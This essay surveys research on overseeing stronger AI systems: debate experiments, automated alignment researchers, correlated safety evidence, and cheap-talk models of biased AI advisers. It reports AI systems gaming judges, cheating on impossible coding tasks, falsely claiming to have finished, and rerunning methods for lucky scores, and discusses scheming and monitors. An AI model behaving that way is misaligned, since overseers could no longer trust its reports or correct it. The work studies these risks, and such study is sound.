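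Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, programming and logic, mostly without hiding any information from them. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy can also be easy to beat, because many experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study with human judges. Its 507 participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

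The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks. The study deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic, and the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. A debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised the group's accuracy by almost nine points. With about 100 people in each of five conditions, the group's final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. In a related condition, which tested people on a different question from the one debated, Carro and colleagues found that 58.4% accuracy was not significantly above chance.

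Combining several people's answers in a vote that gave more weight to the more confident people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with others did not measurably improve accuracy.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which is a reason not to fill a panel with copies of the same judge.

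The study didn't hide a text from these participants, but they mainly lacked knowledge of the subject and could have looked up most of the answers. It therefore provides little evidence about whether debate helps people with questions that are too hard for them.

### What happens as the gap grows

Debate also has to keep working during training, when the debaters have many chances to discover the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw each problem and solution, so its disadvantage was lower ability. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

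When the judge worked alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Keeping accuracy high after the peak matters more than the small gain at the peak, because a company without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

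The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They note that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less reassuring, because the critic learned to win with spurious objections even as accuracy improved. According to Kenton and colleagues, that experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, and limited how long the model could reason. It is unclear whether these differences explain the contrast.

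A weaker judge was easier to fool, though an extra round of debate could compensate. The gap in ability was modest in this experiment, since the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Engels and colleagues (2025) systematically studied larger gaps in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a contest over hidden weaknesses in code, and a wargame. They gave Elo ratings to the overseer and the system it supervised. Elasky and colleagues report that, for a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but that it succeeded less often in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

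This suggests supervising in small steps, with each AI system overseeing one only slightly stronger than itself. But if oversight worked 90% of the time at each of five steps, and the failures were independent, the whole chain would work only about 59% of the time.

All of these experiments used questions or games with a known correct result, which the researchers needed to count the judges' mistakes. A company that held a debate about its new filter would have no known answer to compare with the verdict. It could test the debaters and the judge on older filters whose effects it already knows, but it would still have to assume that they do as well on the new one.

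## Overseeing research whose direction the AI chooses

The company can test its debaters on old filters because it knows how those filters turned out, but it has no such record for research that nobody did. Suppose it lets the automated researcher plan its own work for six months. The researcher picks four projects out of forty candidates, all four about filtering text, and delivers sound results on each. The overseer can check every result and still not know whether the company should have spent those months on filtering.

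A research agenda is the set of choices about which questions to study, which results to follow up and when to stop. AI companies say that people still make most of these choices. If an AI agent made them, its overseer would have to judge the choices as well as the finished work.

### What the results leave out

There are 91,390 possible agendas of four projects chosen from forty, and the company sees the results of only one. It can compare two filters by training two models, but comparing two agendas would take another six months of research, and by then the company would probably be using different agents.

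Even if an agent's reports are accurate, the agent may have failed to ask an important question. For example, if it never asked whether its filters make models worse at admitting uncertainty, its reports will contain no experiment on this for the overseer to criticise. She has to think of the question herself, then decide whether it was more worth studying than the questions the agent chose.

An agent's decision to drop an idea is also hard to judge. Suppose a new training method would raise the test score by one point on average, and random variation in a single trial has a standard deviation of one point, as it did for the filters. The agent drops any idea whose measured gain is less than two standard deviations. With one trial, the threshold is two points, so the agent drops the method about 84% of the time. With nine trials, the standard deviation of the average falls to a third of a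 point and the threshold to two-thirds of a point, so the agent drops the method about 16% of the time.

In both cases, the log correctly records that the agent tested the method and found no clear gain. To see that the agent gave up too early, the overseer has to notice the number of trials and have some idea of how promising the method was.

### Research that people can check and research they can only argue about

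The distinction between judging an output and judging the process behind it comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith asks whether people could judge this research if AI systems did it about as well as the best human experts.

He argues that what an output proves depends on who produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it contains more detail than she thinks he could invent. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would prove much less. A code reviewer may reliably catch innocent mistakes but not flaws a colleague has deliberately hidden, so she can trust her review more if she has good reason to think the colleague is honest. People often have such reasons to trust human colleagues but have fewer to trust AI systems.

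When people can't judge an output well, they have to rely more on what they know about the process that produced it. Carlsmith suggests studying how a system's behaviour carries over from tasks people can mark to tasks they can't. Researchers could train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. The results would be evidence of how it behaves on problems too hard for them to mark. But this fails if the system deliberately behaves better on tasks that people can mark.

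Carlsmith also divides research by how people can check it. The right-hand column applies his three kinds to the company's work.

| Kind of research | How people check it | A question about filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable ("number-go-up") | They see whether an agreed number improved | Does the filter raise the test score? |
| Empirical ("normal science") | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Why does text with numbered steps help? |
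| Conceptual | They think and argue about it | Is filtering the right thing to work on? |

People have a good record of judging empirical research, because experiments and mathematics expose many of their mistakes. Their record is much weaker in philosophy, futurism and political debate, where experts go on disagreeing. Carlsmith calls research conceptual if people can't check it with experiments or mathematics when they need to decide. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could test it. Strategies and safety cases often are conceptual research. Choosing a research agenda is also largely conceptual, because the results arrive after the choice.

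Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because he thinks companies could automate empirical research first, then use that research to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether people find mistakes with AI help that they had missed without it. They could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and score its forecasts of what happened next.

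This plan works only if companies can automate conceptual research without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Carlsmith thinks they probably can. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation for commercial reasons, since they need it to automate almost any research. But a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe might be impossible to undo, whereas a mistake in ordinary AI research may waste only one training run.

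### How research could mislead without anyone intending it

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are less optimistic. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and examine a plan in which each generation of agents does the research needed to align the next. They assume that the agents aren't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument has five steps:

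1. Before a company deploys a new generation, it needs an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't scheming.
2. Nobody can safely measure this directly, because that would mean giving the new agents opportunities to do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.
3. Making that judgement is a fuzzy task, one that has no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Combining many findings into a single probability is another, and so is steering a body of research.
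4. Human review therefore misses some errors in this work, and training agents on human approval can teach them to make the errors people miss.
5. In most sciences, later research exposes such errors. Here, a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

The first four steps apply to human researchers too. For decades, physicists believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-generated research could be harder to find.

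Training on human approval creates optimisation pressure that removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 that they catch 10% of the time. If training removes every type of error caught in the first review, 10 of the easy errors and 90 of the hard ones remain. At the same catch rates, reviewers would find only 18% of the remaining errors in a second review, compared with 50% in the first. The work would look much cleaner, but the number of errors they miss would fall only from 100 to 82.

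Agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could see the file name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

People may be unable to understand some arguments that use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns an AI system has learned from enormous amounts of data. A reviewer couldn't find an error in such an argument even if someone told her which page it was on.

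Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that today's models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures support the worry about honesty, but the developers caught this behaviour, so the figures don't show how many errors survive careful review. Bowkis and colleagues address that question with an argument rather than data.

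### Why ten studies can be worth one

Their other reason is that people can reach the wrong conclusion when they combine findings, even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty. This can happen because copies of the same model have the same weights and training, so their mistakes are likely to be correlated.

Suppose an overseer starts with even odds that the new agents are safe, and each of ten studies would, on its own, double those odds. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the agents are unsafe. If all ten share one source of error, so that they are right or wrong together, they count as only one study. The odds then rise only to 2 to 1, which leaves a 33% chance that the agents are unsafe.

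Even a small chance of a shared error can greatly weaken the combined evidence from several studies. Suppose each study has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the agents are safe and a 40% chance if they aren't. Each favourable result then doubles the odds that the agents are safe, and ten independent ones multiply those odds by 1,024. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that all ten studies share a flaw that makes every result favourable, whether or not the agents are safe. The probability of ten favourable results is then about 11.6% if the agents are safe and about 1.0% if they aren't, so the ten results multiply the odds by only about 11.5.

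Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why agents behave as they do. An overseer might notice that, but other connections are harder to see. A connection can also become important suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed agents couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

People will plausibly know that much AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. The main harm would then be wasted effort, because a million papers would change people's minds no more than a few thousand used to. But discounting each study separately doesn't remove the problem. If the overseer lets each of the ten studies raise the odds by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the odds still reach about 58 to 1, which is far too high if the studies share one source of error.

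Engineers who test safety-critical machines offer another reply. They list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests cover, which replaces part of a vague judgement with a count. Applied to AI agents, this method could reveal that nobody had tested them in some important situation, but it can't show that an honesty test measures honesty.

### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do fuzzy tasks reliably, and they see two main ways to achieve this. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can mark, and rely on the skill to carry over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design good new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

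The other is scalable oversight, such as debate. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods are poor at combining correlated probabilities, because most were designed for arguments in which each conclusion follows from smaller claims. Some of the smaller claims will also still need judgement.

They suggest several ways to make progress:

- Researchers could use questions that experts can answer and other people can't. The experts' answers would show how much a method of oversight helps the others.
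- They could give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, and compare the agents' decisions with what worked.
- One team could hide errors in a collection of papers, and another could look for them with AI help.
- Agents could replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people have time to check. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its success would show how much they had preserved.

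The last idea would reduce both the reading and the number of correlations to track. But if the original papers share an error, studies designed to preserve their conclusions may preserve the error too. Planting errors on purpose seems more informative, for the same reason that it is a good test of human reviewers. These are still research proposals, and a company couldn't yet rely on any of them to approve an agenda.

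### When people supply the score

In two studies, agents chose their own methods but people chose the problem and how to score it. The April study, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, concerned weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup a weak model teaches a stronger one, as people may someday have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

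PGR = (score of the strong model after weak teaching − score of the weak model) / (best possible score of the strong model − score of the weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% if trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. If it reaches only 60%, the PGR is 0.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing results and code in a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

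The gains transferred only partly beyond the chat tasks the agents had worked on. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse at coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so this isn't strong evidence that such methods fail on large models. But a score of 0.97 on two small models is little guide to what will work elsewhere.

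The study also supports the concern about correlated outputs. The researchers had given each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these starting points, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still did almost three times as well as the human researchers. Requiring the copies to propose ideas, plan and write code in a fixed order also hurt their progress badly.

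Some agents cheated. On mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified the result. They could recognise the cheating because they knew what the score was supposed to measure.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten problems in small models, including deception, sycophancy, and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in data. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. With each method, they could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

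For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would score 20/40, or 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

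For comparison, 28 researchers with published work on these problems contributed 30 ideas for seven of them. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The agents could learn from their failures, and their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

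A second comparison is more relevant to who should choose the direction. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs, each started from one of the human ideas, with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in the first group could abandon the human idea after trying it fairly, and all the agents could read the human literature. The result suggests that a human idea for a method added little. The comparison doesn't show whether people were needed to choose the ten problems or the measures of success, because people had chosen both in advance.

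Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. They passed because each drop was within the check's margin of error. A company that looked only at the safety scores and whether a method passed wouldn't notice the loss.

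The agents also tended to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which they had taken from a well-known paper. They still improved the scores, but if that technique had a flaw that the tests missed, nearly all of the attempts would share it.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the detected cheating produced a winning method. The monitor may have missed other cases, though, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to evade it.

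A smaller experiment came closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. This makes it more plausible that the approach could work on leading models, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on the same audit that was used to measure success.

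### When nobody supplies a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no numerical score to improve, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

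Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors liked their literature reviews and initial ideas. But the agents were bad at deciding which ideas to pursue and when to give up on them.

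Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few possible signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent later made a fundamental change of direction, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

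AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They might have done better with a reviewer that could make them start over. However, both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents reported their negative results and dropped their more marketable claims, which fits the view that an AI system can choose a poor direction without meaning to mislead anyone. Experts who had spent months on the same questions could see that the agents' papers were bad, so these papers weren't the convincing but subtly wrong research that Bowkis and colleagues fear. An overseer who had never studied the questions might have found the problems harder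 to see.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they were already known for their position in the debate over rapid AI progress, which could have influenced the study. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, so the result probably isn't specific to one model. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

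### Doing the research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) of Meta call on developers to stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers build and test AI systems specifically for their ability to do research with people. People and AI systems would choose problems, design tests, plan experiments and analyse failures together. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster than full automation, because people and AI systems have different strengths, and expect it to be safer, because people could steer the work at every stage.

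Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some support in a follow-up study, *Aligning Autoresearch*. They asked one of Meta's models to create benchmarks for other automated researchers. A good benchmark has to be hard, because one that every model passes reveals little. It also has to be valid, because models score low on impossible tasks too. One benchmark tested whether an AI system could tell if a reply to a reviewer had addressed the reviewer's criticism of a paper.

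Claude Opus 5, which did not help build the benchmark, scored 98 out of 100 when the agent chose everything itself. On the benchmark about replies, it scored 83.1 when a person had described the goal in one sentence and 65.9 when a person had written detailed instructions. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, it scored 90.7 with one sentence and 84.4 with detailed instructions. Human direction also made the benchmarks more likely to pass the validity checks.

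The evidence is limited. The result without human help comes from a single run on a topic the agent chose, and each benchmark had only ten problems. People who gave detailed instructions also supplied selected source material, so it's unclear which of the two helped more. The same model built the benchmarks and ran the validity checks.

The apparent conflict with the August study, in which human ideas made no difference, may come from a difference in the tasks. In that study, people had already decided what to measure and the agents only had to find a method, while Meta's agent had to decide what was worth measuring. Together, the studies suggest that human direction currently helps most with choosing the goal and the test. These are also the kinds of choices people can learn least about from a finished result.

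The argument that co-improvement is faster may not last. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI systems to outpace people in more and more areas, and once agents work faster alone, keeping people involved will slow a company down. People can also take part in every stage of research while controlling very little of it, for example if they accept every suggestion the agent makes.

### Conditions on continuing

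In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of control, in which a developer must make safety cases before training continues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which includes training it) and to release. By contrast, OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

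Requiring a safety case during training would give people a chance to stop before a new system is finished. If agents had chosen the training method, people would at least have to hear an argument for it before the company spent more on it. But they could approve that argument without knowing which alternatives the agents had ignored.

The warning about correlated evidence applies to this proposal because a safety case combines many findings into one judgement. If agents write the case, run the experiments behind it and help people review it, the same mistake could affect all three. People could reduce this risk by using different models and asking outside experts to check the main assumptions, but this takes time, as the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case showed.

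In the same month, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They sought transparency and agreements that would affect the whole industry rather than one laboratory's methods.

Developers could make the gaps in a research agenda easier to see by disclosing which projects their agents had rejected and how much they had spent on each before giving up. Outsiders might then notice that every agent had ignored the same question, and could ask, as in a comprehension audit, whether anyone at the company can explain why. But companies would have a strong reason to keep such a list secret, because competitors would learn from it which ideas had failed.

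Agreements between companies could make it easier for each to leave decisions to people. A company that stops for three weeks to review a research agenda falls three weeks behind its competitors unless they stop too. Each company would also need a way to check that the others were keeping the agreement. Outsiders can see a large data centre from the road, but not whether a person or an AI agent chose the experiments running inside it.

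## What people can learn from AI advisers with conflicting aims

An overseer who can't judge a proposal herself can ask other AI systems about it, but those systems may have aims of their own. Training may have led one to favour whatever makes models cheaper to build and another to favour caution. Each system tries to influence what the overseer does, whereas systems in a debate try to win the argument.

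Economists have studied this situation for over forty years, usually with lobbyists, lawyers or consultants as the advisers. Their models describe an adviser only by what it knows and what it wants, and leave out how it thinks, so they are a good way to find out how much an overseer can learn from advisers whose decision procedures she doesn't understand.

### One adviser whose claims she can't check

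Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists now call cheap talk, in which an adviser can say anything without penalty and the listener can't verify it. Suppose the data filter has a strictness setting between 0 and 1. The best setting, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the adviser knows it. The overseer chooses a setting y and loses (y − θ)², so she wants y to equal θ. The adviser loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to exceed θ by its bias, b.

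Let b be 0.1. If the overseer believed every report, the adviser would report 0.5 when the best setting was 0.4. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, it would add 0.2 instead. The adviser can adjust to any correction she makes, so she can't learn the exact best setting from its reports.

But she can get a vague answer. Suppose the adviser says only whether the best setting is below or above 0.3, and she chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the best setting is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers 0.15 if the best setting is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 if it is higher. It therefore has no reason to lie, and she has no reason to ignore it. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither participant can gain by changing strategy alone.

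In this model, the number of different messages the adviser can usefully send is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, 0.05 allows three, and 0.1 allows two. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the adviser can tell the listener nothing. Crawford and Sobel also show, under some further assumptions, that the listener does better as her preferences and the adviser's become more similar, provided the two settle on the most informative equilibrium. They may not, because there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser's messages convey no information and the listener ignores them.

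Without advice, the overseer would choose 0.5, and her average squared error would be about 0.083. Even two messages reduce it to about 0.031.

### Facts an adviser can hide but not fake

An overseer can check some of what an adviser tells her. For example, if the adviser shows her a document that the filter discarded, she can read it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie.

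Suppose an adviser wants her to adopt the filter and has the results of ten tests, which she can rerun. If it shows her only seven, she can assume that the other three are as bad as possible, because an adviser with a better result would gain by showing it. The adviser will therefore hide only results that are as bad as she assumes, so she can learn all ten results from one biased adviser.

This works only if she knows that there were ten tests, that the adviser has all the results, and that its aim is to get the filter adopted.

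Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between advisers solves this problem. A sophisticated listener who knows which facts to ask for and what the advisers prefer may not need competition. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough, but it can help a great deal when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, an adviser that wants the filter rejected will show the listener a bad result on the minority dialect even if she didn't ask for it.

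For every mistake she might make, though, some adviser has to know the relevant fact and gain by revealing it. Two advisers that both favour cheap training might disagree about the filter but both keep quiet about a dialect test that would lead to expensive new data collection.

### A second opinion on claims she can't check

With cheap talk, the direction of the second adviser's bias matters a great deal. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a listener who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn, and shows that consulting both is never beneficial if they are biased in the same direction. If one adviser wants the filter 0.1 too strict and another wants it 0.2 too strict, the overseer does just as well by asking only the less biased one.

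If the advisers are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. An adviser biased toward a laxer filter has a reason to object when the other exaggerates. The overseer still doesn't learn everything from one round of advice, but she may if the advisers can also rebut each other. An earlier version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (1999), concludes that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value", so there are limits to how far apart the advisers can usefully be.

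Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when a question has several dimensions and there is more than one adviser, full revelation of the advisers' information is almost always possible in equilibrium, however large the conflict of interest.

Suppose the overseer must choose both the filter's strictness and the amount of safety testing. The best values are 0.4 for strictness and 0.5 for testing. Adviser A wants both set 0.2 above their best values. Adviser B wants strictness set 0.2 above its best value and testing 0.2 below.

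The overseer asks A only for the difference between the two values, because A's bias raises both equally and so doesn't affect the difference. She asks B only for the sum, because B's bias raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount, which doesn't affect the sum. A can't change the sum, and whatever the sum is, A prefers the true difference, so it has no reason to misreport it. The same reasoning applies to B, with the sum and difference swapped. A reports a difference of −0.1 and B reports a sum of 0.9, from which she works out that the strictness should be 0.4 and the testing 0.5.

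The advisers have to report simultaneously. With quadratic losses like these, *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* shows it is sufficient that their biases don't lie along the same line. If A and B both wanted only a stricter filter, she could trust them about testing but not about strictness.

People can partly do this in practice. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) had subjects play a simple version with two dimensions and two possible values on each. Listeners learned more from two senders than from one. How much they learned depended on details such as how many different messages the senders could use.

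### When competition leaves people knowing less

The advisers discussed so far already have the relevant information, but an automated researcher also decides which experiments to run. In Bayesian persuasion, an adviser commits to an experiment before anyone knows the result, and the listener sees the result before acting. The adviser can't lie, but it can choose an experiment that is likely to lead the listener to the decision it wants.

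Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition between such advisers can either increase or decrease the information people get. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies, each with a drug that has a one-in-five chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can reveal whether its own drug works well for each patient, or reveal nothing. Their shares of the market are:

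| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25% each | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% each |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies merged, they would reveal everything, because doing so would let them sell to 68% of patients instead of 50%.

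The result changes if each company can run trials of both drugs, because neither can then stop the other from informing patients. In general, if each adviser acting alone can bring about any more informative outcome that is possible, competition can't leave people with strictly less information than the advisers would choose to reveal together. This holds whatever the advisers want, as long as they don't choose their experiments at random.

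The overseer may therefore learn less from two AI systems that each test only their own filter than from one system that tests both. She can avoid this problem by giving both systems access to both filters and enough computing power to run any test, without knowing anything about how they work.

Under the theorem, the listener may still learn little, since the advisers might all prefer to reveal nothing. In an earlier working paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) also warn that competing advisers may end up revealing different facts from those they would have revealed together, which can leave the listener worse off. Experiments with people have been fairly encouraging. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two competing advisers revealed more in total than one.

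### When several misaligned advisers can replace an aligned one

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of theory to AI systems in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask when consulting several misaligned systems serves a person nearly as well as consulting one that shares her aims exactly.

Their answer depends on whether some mixture of the advisers' aims matches hers. Let u(a, y) be her utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the utility of adviser i. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

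|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The set of all such mixtures is called the convex hull of the advisers' utilities, so the condition is that her utility, apart from the constant, lies within ε of this hull. The weights have to exist, but she doesn't have to know them.

Suppose she gives equal weight to speed and safety, while one adviser values only speed and another values only safety. Neither adviser shares her aims, but an equal mixture of their aims matches hers exactly, so ε is 0. If the advisers are hiding a fact that would lead her to a better choice, that choice must improve either speed or safety. At least one of them would therefore gain by telling her.

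Now suppose that one adviser gives speed a weight of 90% and the other gives it 70%. Every mixture of the two gives speed at least 70%, so her weights lie outside the hull. Suppose also that both advisers know a fact she doesn't, and that it would lead her to choose an option with 0.2 more safety and 0.1 less speed. Learning it would raise her utility by 0.05 but lower the first adviser's by 0.07 and the second's by 0.01, so both would keep quiet.

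Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, she gets at least

U* − 2ε

where U* is what she would get with a perfectly aligned adviser. The theorem assumes that an aligned adviser could tell her which action is best. Each adviser commits in advance to how it will answer, much as a company fixes a model's parameters before releasing it. She knows these rules, talks to all the advisers, and makes the best use of what she hears.

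The proof starts from any equilibrium and has one adviser switch to advising her exactly as an aligned one would. She then learns her best action, whichever adviser switches. In equilibrium, no adviser gains from switching, so the weighted average of their gains is zero or less. That average is within 2ε of her own gain, so an aligned adviser could improve her outcome by at most 2ε.

With the two advisers that favour speed, ε is 0.2, so this bound allows her to lose up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

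The advisers also have to take each other into account. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge then averages 5/3, instead of the 2 she would get if every verdict were correct, even though she hears both lawyers and her utility is the sum of theirs.

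### Where a suitable set of advisers might come from

Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each system prefers better treatment but also favours its own company's drugs. One company's extra sale is another's lost sale, so these preferences cancel out when the systems' aims are averaged, leaving the doctor's aim. This requires all the relevant companies to take part. A preference they all share, such as for prescribing a drug over recommending exercise, wouldn't cancel out.

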